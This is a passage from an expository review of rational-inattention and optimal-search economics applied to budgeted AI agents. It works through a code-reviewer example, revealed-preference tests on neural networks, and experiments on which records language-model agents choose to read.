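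This could be useful to people who deploy agents, since they often change what an agent may do, for instance by withdrawing permission to merge code. But the result for smaller menus assumes that every combination of finitely many beliefs consistent with the prior is available at some finite cost, and that the cost varies smoothly. A reviewer with one log and two files violates the first assumption, because no number of tokens would make its verdict infallible. Removing a file, unlike removing an action, also changes the cost function, which the analyst is assumed to know.

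### Replacing a search with a single cost

The formulas so far assume that an agent gets all its information at once, but agents learn in steps. Economists have worked out when this simplification is harmless, and their results show what it leaves out.

Morris and Strack (2019), in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information Costs*, study a problem that the statistician Abraham Wald posed in 1945. An agent watches a noisy signal, pays for as long as it watches, and decides when to stop. In their version there are two states, and the signal drifts upwards in one and downwards in the other. They prove that some stopping rule produces any distribution of final beliefs that averages to the prior, and that the expected cost depends only on this distribution. If watching costs the same at every moment, the cost is proportional to the expected rise in

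L(b) = b ln(b/(1 − b)) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/b),

where b is the probability that the agent gives to one of the states. If the charge is instead proportional to b(1 − b), so that watching gets cheaper as the agent grows more certain, the total is the entropy cost.

The code reviewer can reach the same beliefs by rerunning a flaky check as by reading the test log. Suppose each run passes a safe change with probability 2/3 and a faulty one with probability 1/3, independently of the other runs. A pass then doubles the odds that the change is safe, and a failure halves them. The prior odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. If the reviewer reruns the check until passes and failures differ by two, it ends with odds of 6 or 0.375, which correspond to probabilities of 0.86 and 0.27 that the change is safe. As with the log, it approves 80% of safe changes and 20% of faulty ones. It needs 3.6 runs on average.

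Two other rules differ in how many times a reviewer runs the check. Under the first, the reviewer always runs it exactly twice. Under the second, the reviewer stops at once with probability 4/9, and otherwise runs the check until passes or failures lead by two. Both rules end with a lead of two passes, a lead of two failures or no lead, with the same probabilities in each state, and both use two runs on average. But the second rule sometimes uses no runs and sometimes uses eight. An analyst who knew only the distribution of final beliefs and the average number of runs could not tell the rules apart.

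Morris and Strack's model determines the stopping rule when the agent needs only two final beliefs, one for approving and one for rejecting. The agent stops as soon as its belief reaches either value. Theory therefore predicts when looking stops for a decision between two actions with a single, endlessly divisible source. There is no order of look-ups to predict in this case, because there is only one source.

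With more states, a single signal can't produce every distribution of beliefs. But for any distribution it can produce, the cost still doesn't depend on how the agent reached it.

*Rational Inattention when Decisions Take Time* (Hébert and Woodford, 2019) lets the agent choose what to observe at each moment and when to stop. The agent can pick from a very flexible class of signals, whose costs meet the usual conditions of one-shot models, and time is also costly. As the time steps shrink, the agent's choice probabilities in each state match those of a one-shot problem with a uniformly posterior-separable cost. Such a cost equals the expected fall in a fixed measure of uncertainty, such as entropy.

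Two different searches can produce the same choices. An agent might gather many small clues and have its belief drift, or look for rare but decisive evidence and have its belief occasionally jump. Hébert and Woodford show that these searches can differ in how long decisions take, so records of timing could distinguish them when choices alone can't.

To predict what form an agent's search will take, the analyst needs to know the agent's attitude to time, which can't be inferred from the payoffs from approving and rejecting. In *Information Acquisition and Time-Risk Preference* (2018), the agent has a fixed target for what it must learn and a limit on how fast it can learn. Every way of reaching the target takes the same time on average. If each hour of delay lowers the agent's payoff by the same amount, all of them are equally good. If the agent discounts the future in the standard way, it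 prefers the most variable finishing time, so it should look for rare decisive evidence. By the same logic, an agent that dislikes variable finishing times should prefer a search of fixed length.

Bloedel and Zhong (2020) give the most general account in *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information*. In their example, a drug company that wants to test a treatment to a given level of confidence can run one large trial, several small trials at once, or several in sequence, using the results of each to design the next. Each step has a direct cost, and the indirect cost is the lowest expected total. They prove that a cost is uniformly posterior-separable exactly when every sequence of steps that yields the same information has the same expected cost. An economist who ignores the sequence on this basis is therefore assuming that the agent is indifferent between sequences, and that assumption can't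 be used to predict the order of the steps.

Token counts don't meet this condition, because the reviewer can reach the same beliefs with fewer tokens by skipping file 2 after a failure on file 1. The reviewer is no longer indifferent between ways of searching, so its search can be predicted, but only by someone who knows the files' contents and lengths.

Bloedel and Zhong trace the difference to how finely the agent can divide information. Direct costs lead to a uniformly posterior-separable total only if gathering the information in tiny noisy pieces costs no more than acquiring it all at once. An agent that opens files can't divide information this way, because each file comes whole. A fixed charge per observation raises a related problem. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (2026) considers a product-testing laboratory that pays such a charge, and notes that a finite batch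 may need more sampling than its average information content suggests. The paper therefore derives the cost per copy for a laboratory that produces a large number of copies together. An agent with only one change to review can't average over many copies.

Costs measured in one setting may also be wrong in another, because the expected number of tokens in a search depends on what the agent believes, even when file lengths are fixed. For the reviewer who starts with file 1, the expected number is 1,000 plus 2,000 times the chance of a pass, which is 2,600 when 60% of changes are safe and 2,900 when 90% are. Bloedel and Zhong prove that, under regularity conditions, every non-trivial cost that results from optimal sequential search depends on the prior.

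An analyst can partly test for such costs without watching the search. *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (de Oliveira and Mensch, 2026) identifies two conditions on an agent's preferences between menus that hold exactly when its costs are posterior-separable and suitably smooth. This class is broader because it lets the measure of uncertainty change with the prior. One condition is that if two menus are each worth no more to the agent than the actions they share, then the combined menu is worth no more either. If either condition failed, that would be evidence against the one-shot formula, but it wouldn't show what the agent reads.

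### When the order does not depend on the stakes

In another group of models, the agent divides a fixed amount of attention among a given list of sources. Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2019), in *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information*, consider these models the better match for physical limits, such as the number of medical tests available in a day. A cap on tool calls is a similar limit. Liang and coauthors find conditions under which an analyst can predict the whole order of attention without knowing what the agent will use the information for.

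Their agent wants to estimate a weighted sum of several unknown attributes. In one of their examples, a governor wants to know the size of an outbreak and can test in different cities. The agent's prior over the attributes is a joint normal distribution, and each source gives a normally distributed signal about one attribute. At every moment the agent divides its attention among the sources, and it chooses when to stop.

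A governor has to make a decision that depends on the total number of cases in two cities, A and B, whose case numbers are independent. The governor's uncertainty has a variance of 1 for A and 1/4 for B, and a full day of testing in either city gives an observation with an error variance of 1. The best place to test is wherever the remaining variance is larger. The governor should therefore test only in A for three days, which lowers its variance to 1/4, and then divide the tests evenly. This plan is the same whether the decision is about a lockdown or an order of vaccines, and whatever the first tests show. The stakes and the results affect only when testing stops.

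This plan gives the total the lowest possible variance at every moment. For normal signals about a single number, lower variance means more information in the Blackwell sense, so the plan is best for every decision and every stopping time. The test results don't change the plan, because they don't affect the variance, which depends on how much testing the governor has done. In general, Liang and colleagues find that the agent starts with the most informative source, adds others at fixed times, and ends with a constant mixture of all of them.

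This works only if the best allocation for a short search can be extended into the best allocation for a longer one. Liang and colleagues compare this to a shopper who never buys less of any good as her income rises. The condition always holds for two sources whose attributes have equal weight in the total. It can fail when the weights are unequal, and the agent must then trade off possible stopping times in a way that depends on its payoffs.

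The code reviewer has a similar conflict. With one call it should read the test log, but with two it can read the files, which take fewer tokens. With more calls it no longer needs the log, but if it has already read the log, it can't undo that. Its sources also aren't normally distributed signals, since a failure on file 1 makes it unnecessary to read file 2. The result of Liang and colleagues is therefore more likely to fit an agent that averages many readings than one that looks for a bug.

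### When permission to continue changes the first look-up

Martin Weitzman's 1979 paper *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* solves another case exactly. An agent faces a set of closed boxes. Each costs something to open and contains a prize of unknown size, and the prizes are independent. The agent opens boxes one at a time, stops when it chooses, and keeps the best prize found.

Suppose the boxes are two documents that may each contain a usable solution to the same problem. Reading document A lowers the net payoff by 1, and A has a solution worth 20 with probability 0.2. Reading document B lowers it by 2, and B has a solution worth 14 with probability 0.5. A document without a usable solution is worth nothing. The table gives the expected net payoff from starting with each document.

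| First look-up | Only one look-up allowed | Second look-up allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| B | 5.0 | 6.6 |

If the agent can make only one look-up, it should read B, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 14 − 2 = 5, compared with 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3 for A. If it can make a second look-up, it should start with A. It finds 20 with probability 0.2 and stops; otherwise it reads B, which has an expected value of 5. The expected total is −1 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.

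Starting with B is worse because the agent always ends up reading A as well. If B contains nothing, A is worth reading. If B contains the solution worth 14, A still offers a 0.2 chance of gaining 6 more, which is worth 1.2, and only 1 is deducted for reading it. The total is −2 + 0.5 × 14.2 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.6. The difference of 0.4 is the 2 deducted for reading B, multiplied by the 0.2 chance that an agent starting with A never has to read it.

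Weitzman's rule gives the right order without comparing whole plans. It assigns each box a threshold, the prize that would make the agent indifferent between keeping that prize and paying to open the box. For A, the threshold r solves 1 = 0.2 × (20 − r), so r = 15. For B, it solves 2 = 0.5 × (14 − r), so r = 10. The agent opens boxes in descending order of threshold and stops once it holds a prize larger than every remaining threshold. A ranks first because the rule gives weight to a small chance of a large prize, which matters more when the agent can fall back on something else. If A cost more than 2 to open, its threshold would drop below 10 and the agent should start with B.

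The documents' contents and costs, and the agent's beliefs and payoffs, are the same in both columns of the table. Only the cap on calls differs, and that changes which document the agent looks up first. An analyst who knew everything about the documents but not the cap could therefore mispredict even the first look-up.

The agent may not know the rules either. Suppose the harness allows a second look-up only with probability s. Starting with A is then worth 3 + 4s and starting with B is worth 5 + 1.6s, so A is better only if s is more than 5/6. An agent that thinks it has a one-in-four chance of losing its second look-up should start with B.

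The outcome also wouldn't reveal the order if the agent can continue after the first document. Whichever document it opens first, it ends up with the solution worth 20 with probability 0.2, the one worth 14 with probability 0.4 and nothing with probability 0.4. The order doesn't change the result in any individual case either. An agent that requested both documents at once would also get the same result in each case, and would net the same 6.6 as one that started with B.

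Weitzman's thresholds work because each box can be valued by itself. The reviewer's two files don't meet this condition, because neither is worth reading without the other. To get both passes using the fewest tokens, the reviewer should start with the file that has the higher chance of failure per token. File 1 has a 20% chance of failing a change and takes 1,000 tokens, while file 2 has a 36% chance and takes 2,000, so the reviewer should read file 1 first. An analyst therefore has to know how the items combine in the decision before choosing a rule to rank them.

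### The cost of deciding what to look at

The theories discussed so far count what an agent reads against its budget, but not the work of deciding what to read. If the budget counts the tokens a language model writes, as Li and colleagues' does, then writing a plan before opening a file leaves fewer tokens for everything else.

In the example of the two documents, starting with A is worth 0.2 more on average than choosing at random. If the compute needed to calculate the thresholds is worth more than 0.2, the agent does better to open either document straight away. But it can't know that the gain is 0.2 without doing the calculation. It could roughly estimate whether the calculation is worthwhile, but the estimate also takes compute, and so does deciding whether to make it. An agent that tried to optimise at every level would therefore never open a document.

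Nicholas Hay, Stuart Russell, David Tolpin and Solomon Eyal Shimony study a version of this problem in their 2012 paper *Selecting Computations*, with the game of Go as one application. A Go program can estimate how good a move is by simulating games that begin with it, but it has time for only a limited number of simulations. The paper treats each simulation as an observation that uses up time. A policy specifies, for every set of estimates the program might have, which simulation to run next or whether to stop and play. Choosing simulations is mathematically the same kind of problem as choosing look-ups.

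They argue that choosing which moves to simulate differs from the better-known bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines. The gambler collects the winnings from every pull and so has a reason to avoid machines that seem poor. A simulated defeat only uses up the program's time, because only the move it finally plays affects the game. The program may therefore be right to simulate a move that looks second best, to see whether it is better than the current favourite.

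This approach stops the regress by assuming a penalty for each simulation but none for choosing which one to run. Calculating the optimal policy usually takes too much computation, so Hay and colleagues derive approximations that take less and estimate how much a simulation would improve the final decision. These did better than bandit-based rules in one-shot decisions and in Go. Hay and colleagues also derive limits on how much an optimal policy samples in certain cases, and show by counterexample that an optimal policy does not always reach a decision.

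An approximation that takes little compute can introduce errors into the order of look-ups. The simplest one looks only one step ahead, so it would never open either of the reviewer's files. Given documents A and B, it would open B first even if it could continue afterwards, because B has the higher net value on its own.

In a trained agent, the learned weights supply the rule that stops the regress, and the agent applies it without first working out whether another rule would be better. Someone who sees an agent open B first can't tell from that alone whether it looks only one step ahead, expects the harness to cut it off, or overestimates how much of the budget A would use. To separate these explanations, the observer would have to change the cap or the amount of budget each look-up uses and see whether the first look-up changes.

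## Tests that use only states and actions

Without knowing an agent's sources or search procedure, an analyst can test whether it behaves as if it learned optimally. The analyst gives the agent several decision problems, records the true state and the agent's action many times in each, and checks whether a single cost of information could explain all the records. Economists developed such tests for people, whose attention is hard to observe. Since 2021, researchers have also applied them to neural networks.

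### Two conditions for optimal learning

*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) gives two conditions that the records must meet. One of these, "no improving action switches", means that the agent could not do better by always replacing one of its actions with another. It applies to each decision problem separately. For a single agent, it is the same as obedience, the condition in Denti and Ravid's theorem.

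"No improving attention cycles" requires that an agent could not have raised its total payoff by using what it learned for one problem in another, and so on around any loop of problems. Suppose an agent answers two sets of equally hard yes-or-no questions. It is right 80% of the time in the set where a right answer pays 1, but only 70% of the time in the set where a right answer pays 10. Its expected payoffs are 0.8 and 7, or 7.8 in total. Swapping the two accuracies would change them to 0.7 and 8, or 8.7 in total, so the agent fails the test.

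No cost function fits this behaviour. The agent chose the higher accuracy when doing so earned it only 0.1 more, so the extra accuracy can't have cost more than 0.1. It chose the lower accuracy when the higher one would have earned it 1 more, so the same extra accuracy must have cost at least 1.

If the agent had instead been right 70% of the time for a prize of 1 and 80% of the time for a prize of 10, the records would pass the test. By the same reasoning, the cost of the extra accuracy would be between 0.1 and 1. Adding a problem with a prize of 5 would narrow this range. The cost would be at most 0.5 if the agent was right 80% of the time on that problem, and at least 0.5 if it was right 70% of the time.

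Because the analyst sees the agent's actions but not what it learned, Caplin and Dean work out the least informative evidence that could have produced those actions. The agent's real evidence must be at least as informative in the Blackwell order, so it would be worth at least as much in any other problem. The calculated gain from swapping evidence between problems is therefore a minimum, and a violation of the test is still a violation whatever the agent really saw.

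Caplin and Dean prove that the two conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, so some cost function explains any records that pass both. That cost function can always be chosen so that learning nothing has zero cost and a more informative source never costs less, so records of this kind can't refute those two assumptions. They can refute the stronger assumption that more information always costs strictly more, because some records pass both conditions but fit no cost function of that type. Denti and Ravid's separation condition depends on this stronger assumption.

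The conditions stay the same if the agent learns in steps and decides after each step whether to continue, as long as the analyst sees only the final choice. The analyst can therefore apply them to a code reviewer that opens file 2 only if it finds no reason in file 1 to reject a change, without knowing that the reviewer works this way.

Sometimes the analyst doesn't need to know the payoffs either. The following example adapts an abstract one from Caplin and Dean to software patches. Suppose a program has one of two faults. Patch A fixes one fault, patch B fixes the other, and patch C fixes both. When all three patches are available, the agent identifies the fault and applies A or B accordingly. When C is withdrawn, it always applies A. With C available, the agent could have fixed the program without identifying the fault, so identifying it must have taken no effort. But then the agent should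 also have identified the fault when C was withdrawn, unless it doesn't care whether the program works.

### Telling a cap from a price

A cost function can assign zero cost to some information and infinite cost to the rest, which amounts to a cap, so the two conditions allow for both caps and costs. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, derive a stricter condition for an agent with a fixed capacity. Such an agent can reuse any way of learning from one problem in all the others at no cost. In each problem, it must therefore earn at least as much as it could have earned with the information it used elsewhere. An agent that is right 70% of the time for a prize of 1 and 80% of the time for a prize of 10 fails this condition, because it could have been right 80% of the time in both.

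In the code reviewer example, doubling the payoffs distinguishes a token charge from a token cap. The reviewer rejected everything under either a charge of 0.10 per 1,000 tokens or a cap of 2,500 tokens. With the payoffs doubled, it read the two files only under the charge.

| | Original payoffs | Doubled payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged reviewer's payoff before the charge | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
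| The same with its information swapped | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

The charged reviewer passes the attention-cycle condition, because swapping lowers the total. It fails the fixed-capacity condition, because at the original payoffs it could have earned 0.24 with the information it used later. The analyst can also infer that the charge for reading the files is between 0.24 and 0.48, and the actual charge averages 0.26. The capped reviewer passes both conditions.

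Passing the fixed-capacity condition is weaker evidence than failing it, because a reviewer that reads both files at either set of payoffs also passes. Such a reviewer might have a high cap, a small penalty for reading or no budget.

The cap must also be the same in every problem. If a harness allowed more tokens for the questions worth 1 than for those worth 10, accuracies of 80% and 70% would be sensible. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) show that allowing an unknown budget to vary between problems gives a weaker test than assuming a cost that the agent subtracts from its payoff. With two problems, the weaker test rejects only if a swap would raise the payoff in one without lowering it in the other. In the example, the swap gains 1 on the valuable questions but loses 0.1 on the others, so the agent passes. An analyst who doesn't know the harness's caps could therefore mistake a change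 of cap for irrational learning.

### How people do on the same tests

Caplin and Dean showed New York University students a screen of 100 red and blue balls and asked them to choose between options whose payoffs depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so only effort limited how much the students learned. In one experiment, 46 students had to tell 49 red balls from 51 for rewards of $2 to $30. They learned more when the reward was higher.

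Another experiment, with 45 students, tested whether a new option could make an old one more popular. The students could choose a certain payoff of 23, or an option that paid 21 if there were 49 red balls and 25 if there were 51. They had little reason to count the balls, because the payoffs were so close. Caplin and Dean then added an option that paid, for example, 40 if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. This made counting worthwhile, and students who counted 51 had a reason to choose the option that paid 25. Caplin and Dean found that adding the new option did make the old one more popular. A model in which people have randomly varying tastes but don't choose what to learn can't explain this result, because in such a model a new option never makes an existing one more popular.

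*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* reanalyses three later experiments in which the reward for a right answer varied. In one, by Dean and Neligh, people again had to tell 49 red balls from 51, and a right answer gave them a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of a cash prize. Their accuracy rose with the reward, from 67% to 71%, 72% and 75%. These results satisfy Caplin and Dean's two conditions but are inconsistent with fixed capacity, under which people could have been as accurate for the small rewards as for the large ones. Caplin and colleagues found the same inconsistency when people judged which shape appeared most often on a screen and when they counted balls.

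They found no strong evidence of it when people judged the size of an angle. One possible reason is that people soon reach the limit of what they can see, after which further effort doesn't help. A language-model agent's accuracy might likewise stay the same as the stakes change because its documents contain no more useful information, rather than because of a cap.

There is less evidence from games, where each player's payoff depends on what the others do. *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025) cites *Rational Inattention in Games* (Almog and Martin, 2023) as finding that human players' behavior is also consistent with a general model of costly learning. Tests with a single decision-maker can't establish this, because what is worth learning in a game depends on how the other players behave.

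### An X-ray classifier with three training objectives

*Modeling Machine Learning* applies the tests to CheXNeXt, a neural network that detects disease in chest X-rays. Caplin, Martin and Marx trained it to detect pneumonia using 112,120 images, about 1.3% of them labelled as showing pneumonia. The network gives each image a score a between 0 and 1. The training loss is −β ln a if the image shows pneumonia and −(1 − β) ln(1 − a) if it doesn't. The weight β sets how heavily missed cases are penalised relative to false alarms.

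The researchers set β to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. They did about 400 training runs at each weight (their technical appendix counts 480 models) and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of chance in training. This took about 1,800 hours of computing. The experiment has an advantage over tests on people because the researchers chose the payoffs and did not have to infer them.

Their first test was for improving action switches. If a group of images has a probability γ of showing pneumonia, the score that minimises the loss is

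a = βγ / [βγ + (1 − β)(1 − γ)].

At β = 0.99, images with a 10% chance of pneumonia should therefore get a score of about 0.92. Caplin and colleagues sorted the scores into ten groups and compared each group's average score with its actual rate of pneumonia. The results were close to the formula's predictions at all three weights, so the scores were consistent with Bayesian updating followed by the best choice of score for the network's objective. A doctor who read 0.92 as a 92% chance of pneumonia would badly overestimate the risk.

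The second test was for fixed capacity. The researchers rescaled the information in each network's scores to suit each of the three objectives. The table gives the resulting losses, multiplied by 100.

| Objective | Network trained at 0.7 | Network trained at 0.9 | Network trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| β = 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| β = 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

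Under fixed capacity, the network trained for an objective should have the lowest loss in that objective's row. Instead, the network trained at 0.7 had the lowest loss for all three objectives, and Caplin and colleagues rejected fixed capacity (p = 0.001). The differences are small, however, and using another network's information would have reduced the loss by at most about 0.4%.

The resources needed for learning can explain why training didn't find the better network every time. The network trained at 0.7 has a lower loss than the one trained at 0.99, by 0.012 under the first objective but only 0.005 under the last, in the table's units. The better information might justify the extra resources in the first case but not in the last. Raising β puts less weight on the images without pneumonia, which are by far the most common, so telling the images apart reduces the overall loss by less.

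The data are consistent with costly learning, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against fixed capacity. By the unrounded estimates, swapping the networks trained at 0.7 and 0.9 would raise the loss under the first objective by 2.548 hundred-thousandths and lower it under the second by 2.529. The total would rise, as costly learning requires, but only by 0.019 hundred-thousandths. When the researchers resampled their data, only 53% of the samples met the condition for costly learning exactly.

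Caplin and colleagues point out that any other pairing of the three networks with the three objectives would have failed, so the test had some power. But there are only six possible pairings, so a random one would have passed one time in six. More weights would make the test harder.

### Choosing an answer and learning to choose

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) suggest why a network can do worse on its own objective than a network trained on a different one. An objective affects both how the network should turn what it has learned into a score and how much it gains from learning more. Weighting pneumonia heavily gives the network the right incentive for scoring but can weaken its incentive to learn.

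With pneumonia weighted 99 to 1, an image with a 10% chance of pneumonia should get a score of 0.92 and an image with a 50% chance should get 0.99, a difference of only 0.07. With equal weights, the scores would be 0.10 and 0.50. Training makes repeated small adjustments that reduce the loss, so it does little to improve discrimination when better discrimination hardly changes the loss.

Autor and colleagues compared training with the 99-to-1 weighting to training without it and rescaling the scores afterwards. They ran each method five times. Training without the weights lowered the average weighted loss by 7% for pneumonia, from 0.805 to 0.749, and by 27% for the cat class in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In almost every case they tried, the worst run without the weights beat the best run with them.

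Better probabilities matter to a user only when they change a decision, and the final classifications improved much less than the probabilities did. With errors weighted in the same way, the score for correct classifications rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia, but only from 0.988 to 0.989 for cats, and it did not change on average for two other chest conditions.

These results are hard to reconcile with fixed capacity, under which training would simply pick the best network available. But they don't establish that the network uses up resources to get information. Training improves the network in small steps and may stop before reaching the best one. Caplin and colleagues call the costs in their model "pseudo-costs" and say that they may be unrelated to the resources the algorithm uses. A cost function of this type describes which networks training tends to reach but doesn't explain why.

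### Learning in training and reading at run time

The X-ray network learned during training, when the objective shaped its weights (the numbers that determine how it processes an image). Once trained, it receives the whole image and performs the same calculation every time. An agent with a token budget learns while it works, deciding which files to open and when to stop. The X-ray result is therefore weak evidence that such an agent, or neural networks in general, would respond more to per-unit penalties than to caps.

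A language-model agent's weights are already fixed when it chooses look-ups. If a developer raises the price of tokens, any change in the agent's choices has to come from information about the price in its input or from habits it learned earlier. In the X-ray experiment, by contrast, each value of β produced a separately trained network, so the experiment compares three different agents rather than one agent under three budgets.

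A test of what an agent reads at run time would vary only the stakes and keep the model, the sources and the prior fixed. The pseudo-costs might still be related to resources. Caplin and colleagues suggest checking whether an algorithm makes more passes through its training data under one objective than under another. A difference would connect their result to the compute used in training, but not to the documents an agent opens after training.

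### Fits with payoffs inferred from behaviour

Vikram Krishnamurthy's group at Cornell had already applied Caplin and Dean's conditions to neural networks. In *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) examined 200 image classifiers of five designs. They treated networks trained for different lengths of time as different agents, and inferred a separate payoff function for each one instead of setting the payoffs. All the designs satisfied both conditions.

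Having so many free payoffs makes the test easier to pass. When Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy required all the networks in a group to share one payoff function, the networks' average passing margin fell to about a twentieth of its earlier size. The inferred payoffs are also hard to interpret as priorities. For one design, the simplest shared payoff function gave recognising a truck about 100 times the value of recognising a ship. With a different schedule for the size of the training steps, recognising a ship had about 12 times the value of recognising a truck. Changing the schedule did not change the reward for recognising either one.

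The fitted model did have some predictive use. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy trained networks on images with various amounts of added noise and estimated payoffs for each amount. They interpolated between these estimates to predict accuracy at a noise level they had left out, with an error of at most 5.9 percentage points for any class of image. This method predicts outcomes from other outcomes, and it doesn't require the networks to have real payoffs.

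Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, is more explicit than the group's earlier work about what the test can establish. Krishnamurthy notes that the analyst needs records from at least two environments, because any cost of information meets the attention-cycle condition when there is only one. If both the payoffs and the information costs are unknown, an agent that is indifferent among all outcomes and has no information costs fits any records. Krishnamurthy recommends requiring the conditions to hold by a positive margin, which rules out that trivial explanation but leaves many others.

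Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, extend the approach to an agent based on Llama, an open language model from Meta. The agent graded texts on a six-level scale of hate speech. Jain and Krishnamurthy inferred the agent's payoffs from 200 pairs of true and assigned grades, and found that the payoffs were generally highest for correct grades, and highest of all for recognising the most hateful texts. They conclude that the agent behaves as a rationally inattentive maximiser of expected payoff.

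The evidence for that conclusion is thin. There are 36 combinations of true and assigned grade, so 200 pairs give fewer than six observations per combination on average, and the payoffs came from the same behaviour they are supposed to explain. The agent also received each text instead of choosing what to read. Jain and Krishnamurthy draw a parallel between rational inattention and self-attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. But self-attention operates on text already in the model's input, so it can't determine whether the model will open another file.

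### Applying the tests to an agent on a budget

To run these tests on the code reviewer, an analyst would need to know which changes were faulty. That is possible with planted bugs but difficult with ordinary code, where some faults are never found. The analyst would also need the same mix of safe and faulty changes and the same files in every problem. If someone shortened the test log between problems, the number of tokens needed to learn the same thing would change, and the attention-cycle condition would no longer apply.

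Payoffs are a further difficulty because a model may not weigh errors in the proportions its instructions specify. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studies the preferences models reveal when they must answer with a single token and no reasoning. It finds that the models' choices resemble those of textbook rational agents, but its estimates vary by nearly a factor of four between model families, enough to change how a model would rank risky investments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that language models look rational in some narrow settings and fragile in others, and that results depend on the prompt and model version. A model may also state one belief and act on another, and would then fail the action-switch condition even if it had read the right things.

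An analyst who doesn't know the payoffs can still estimate the cost of information by making stronger assumptions. In *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, Wang (2026) does this for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for short paid tasks, without observing how each worker feels about each task. The method needs pay to vary for reasons unrelated to the workers' tastes, and it needs a second variable that affects only the cost of learning about a task. It also assumes the entropy cost, which a reviewer with files of fixed size does not face. In Wang's model, halving the cost of information would raise the average chance that a worker takes a task from 2.6% to 8.9%.

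Collecting enough choices is easier with language models than with people. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash chose among Apple Watches from 8,807 different menus. Each model made 2,000 choices per menu, or about 17.6 million in all. The experiment tests whether the models' preferences are consistent, not what they choose to learn. A similar number of code reviews would take far more tokens, since each one involves opening and reading files.

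Even perfect records of states and actions would not reveal the search procedure. The reviewer's four procedures for reading the log or the files all lead to the same approval rates, so any test that uses only these records gives the same result for all four.

The tests can also miss waste. If the charged reviewer read 20,000 tokens per change at the doubled payoffs, instead of only the two files, it would spend 2.00 on information worth 0.48. It would pass both of Caplin and Dean's conditions as long as its approvals stayed the same. An analyst could detect the waste by adding the token bill to the records, but would still not know which files the reviewer had opened, or in what order.

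## Experiments on which items agents choose to read

Some researchers study look-ups directly by building small tasks in which they can calculate the best look-up and compare it with the agent's choice. If agents chose well, a forecaster would need only that calculation. Otherwise, the forecaster would also need to know which model is choosing, and perhaps the exact wording of its instructions.

### Records that are better left unread

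Most tests of agents treat reading as harmless apart from the time or money it takes. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) studies what agents do when reading a record can remove an option. In each of 60 short stories, an agent wants some event to have happened. It can read records one at a time and then travel back in time once to change something. Under one rule, records only inform the agent. Under the other, which Zhang calls the lock rule, everything the agent has read stays true after it travels back, so reading a record can block a change the agent needs. A solver calculates the chance of success after every possible next step.

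In one story, a dance takes place only if a golden dragon head was on the troupe's van and the troupe goes to the right gate. The chance that someone loaded the head is 30%, and the right gate is equally likely to be east or west. The agent can go back and load the head itself, and it can tell the troupe which gate to use. A parade notice names the right gate. A photo taken after the van left shows whether the head was still in the hall.

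| Records read | Best chance of success if reading only informs | Best chance of success under the lock rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Notice | 100% | 100% |
| Photo | 50% | 15% |
| Photo and notice | 100% | 30% |

Under the lock rule, the agent should read the notice and load the head without looking at the photo. If it looks at the photo, there is a 70% chance that it will see the head still on its stand. It then can't load the head, and the dance can't happen. In the other 30% of cases, the head is already on the van and the agent needs only the notice. Looking at the photo first therefore cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

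An agent that reads both records knows more than one that reads only the notice, but it does worse. Blackwell's result and Denti and Ravid's theorem don't cover this case, because both assume that look-ups do nothing except inform the agent. Zhang's experiment tests whether agents notice when that assumption fails. Zhang mentions two cases outside time travel where it can fail: read receipts, which tell a sender that someone has seen a message, and laboratory tests that use up their only sample.

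Half of the stories contain a trap, a record like the photo that the agent should leave unread under the lock rule. Zhang ran five models 12 times on each of these 30 stories. DeepSeek Flash read the trap in 4% of runs and succeeded in 89%, close to the 91% an optimal agent would achieve. Claude Haiku 5.5 read it in 28% of runs and succeeded in 82%, followed by GPT-6 Luna (39% and 76%), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (56% and 67%) and the older GPT-4o-mini (72% and 45%). Nearly all of these reads lowered the chance of success.

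A forecast that the agent will make the optimal choice and leave the trap unread is therefore right 96% of the time for DeepSeek Flash but only 44% of the time for Sonnet. Assuming that a model reads everything, or as little as possible, also predicts its choices poorly. Another 15 stories contain a record that the agent must read to act optimally. DeepSeek Flash, Haiku, Luna and Sonnet read it in 89% to 100% of runs. In the same stories, Luna and Sonnet also read a harmful record in about a quarter of runs.

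Haiku, Luna and Sonnet, the three models that often read traps but otherwise played well, seem to have understood the lock rule. After a trap had blocked a change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted that change. Sonnet attempted it in 39% of cases, but nearly always wrote that it would fail. For all three, at least 97% of the loss in expected success came from the reading rather than from what they did afterwards.

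Haiku's reply in another story suggests how the mistake can happen. The agent could act at once with a 60% chance of success, or first read a photo that had a 70% chance of making success impossible. Haiku worked out the 60% correctly and saw that a bad result would ruin the task, but it read the photo without comparing the two options. In one of the few replies where it gave reasons, DeepSeek Flash noted that reading the photo could only reduce its chances, and it acted at once.

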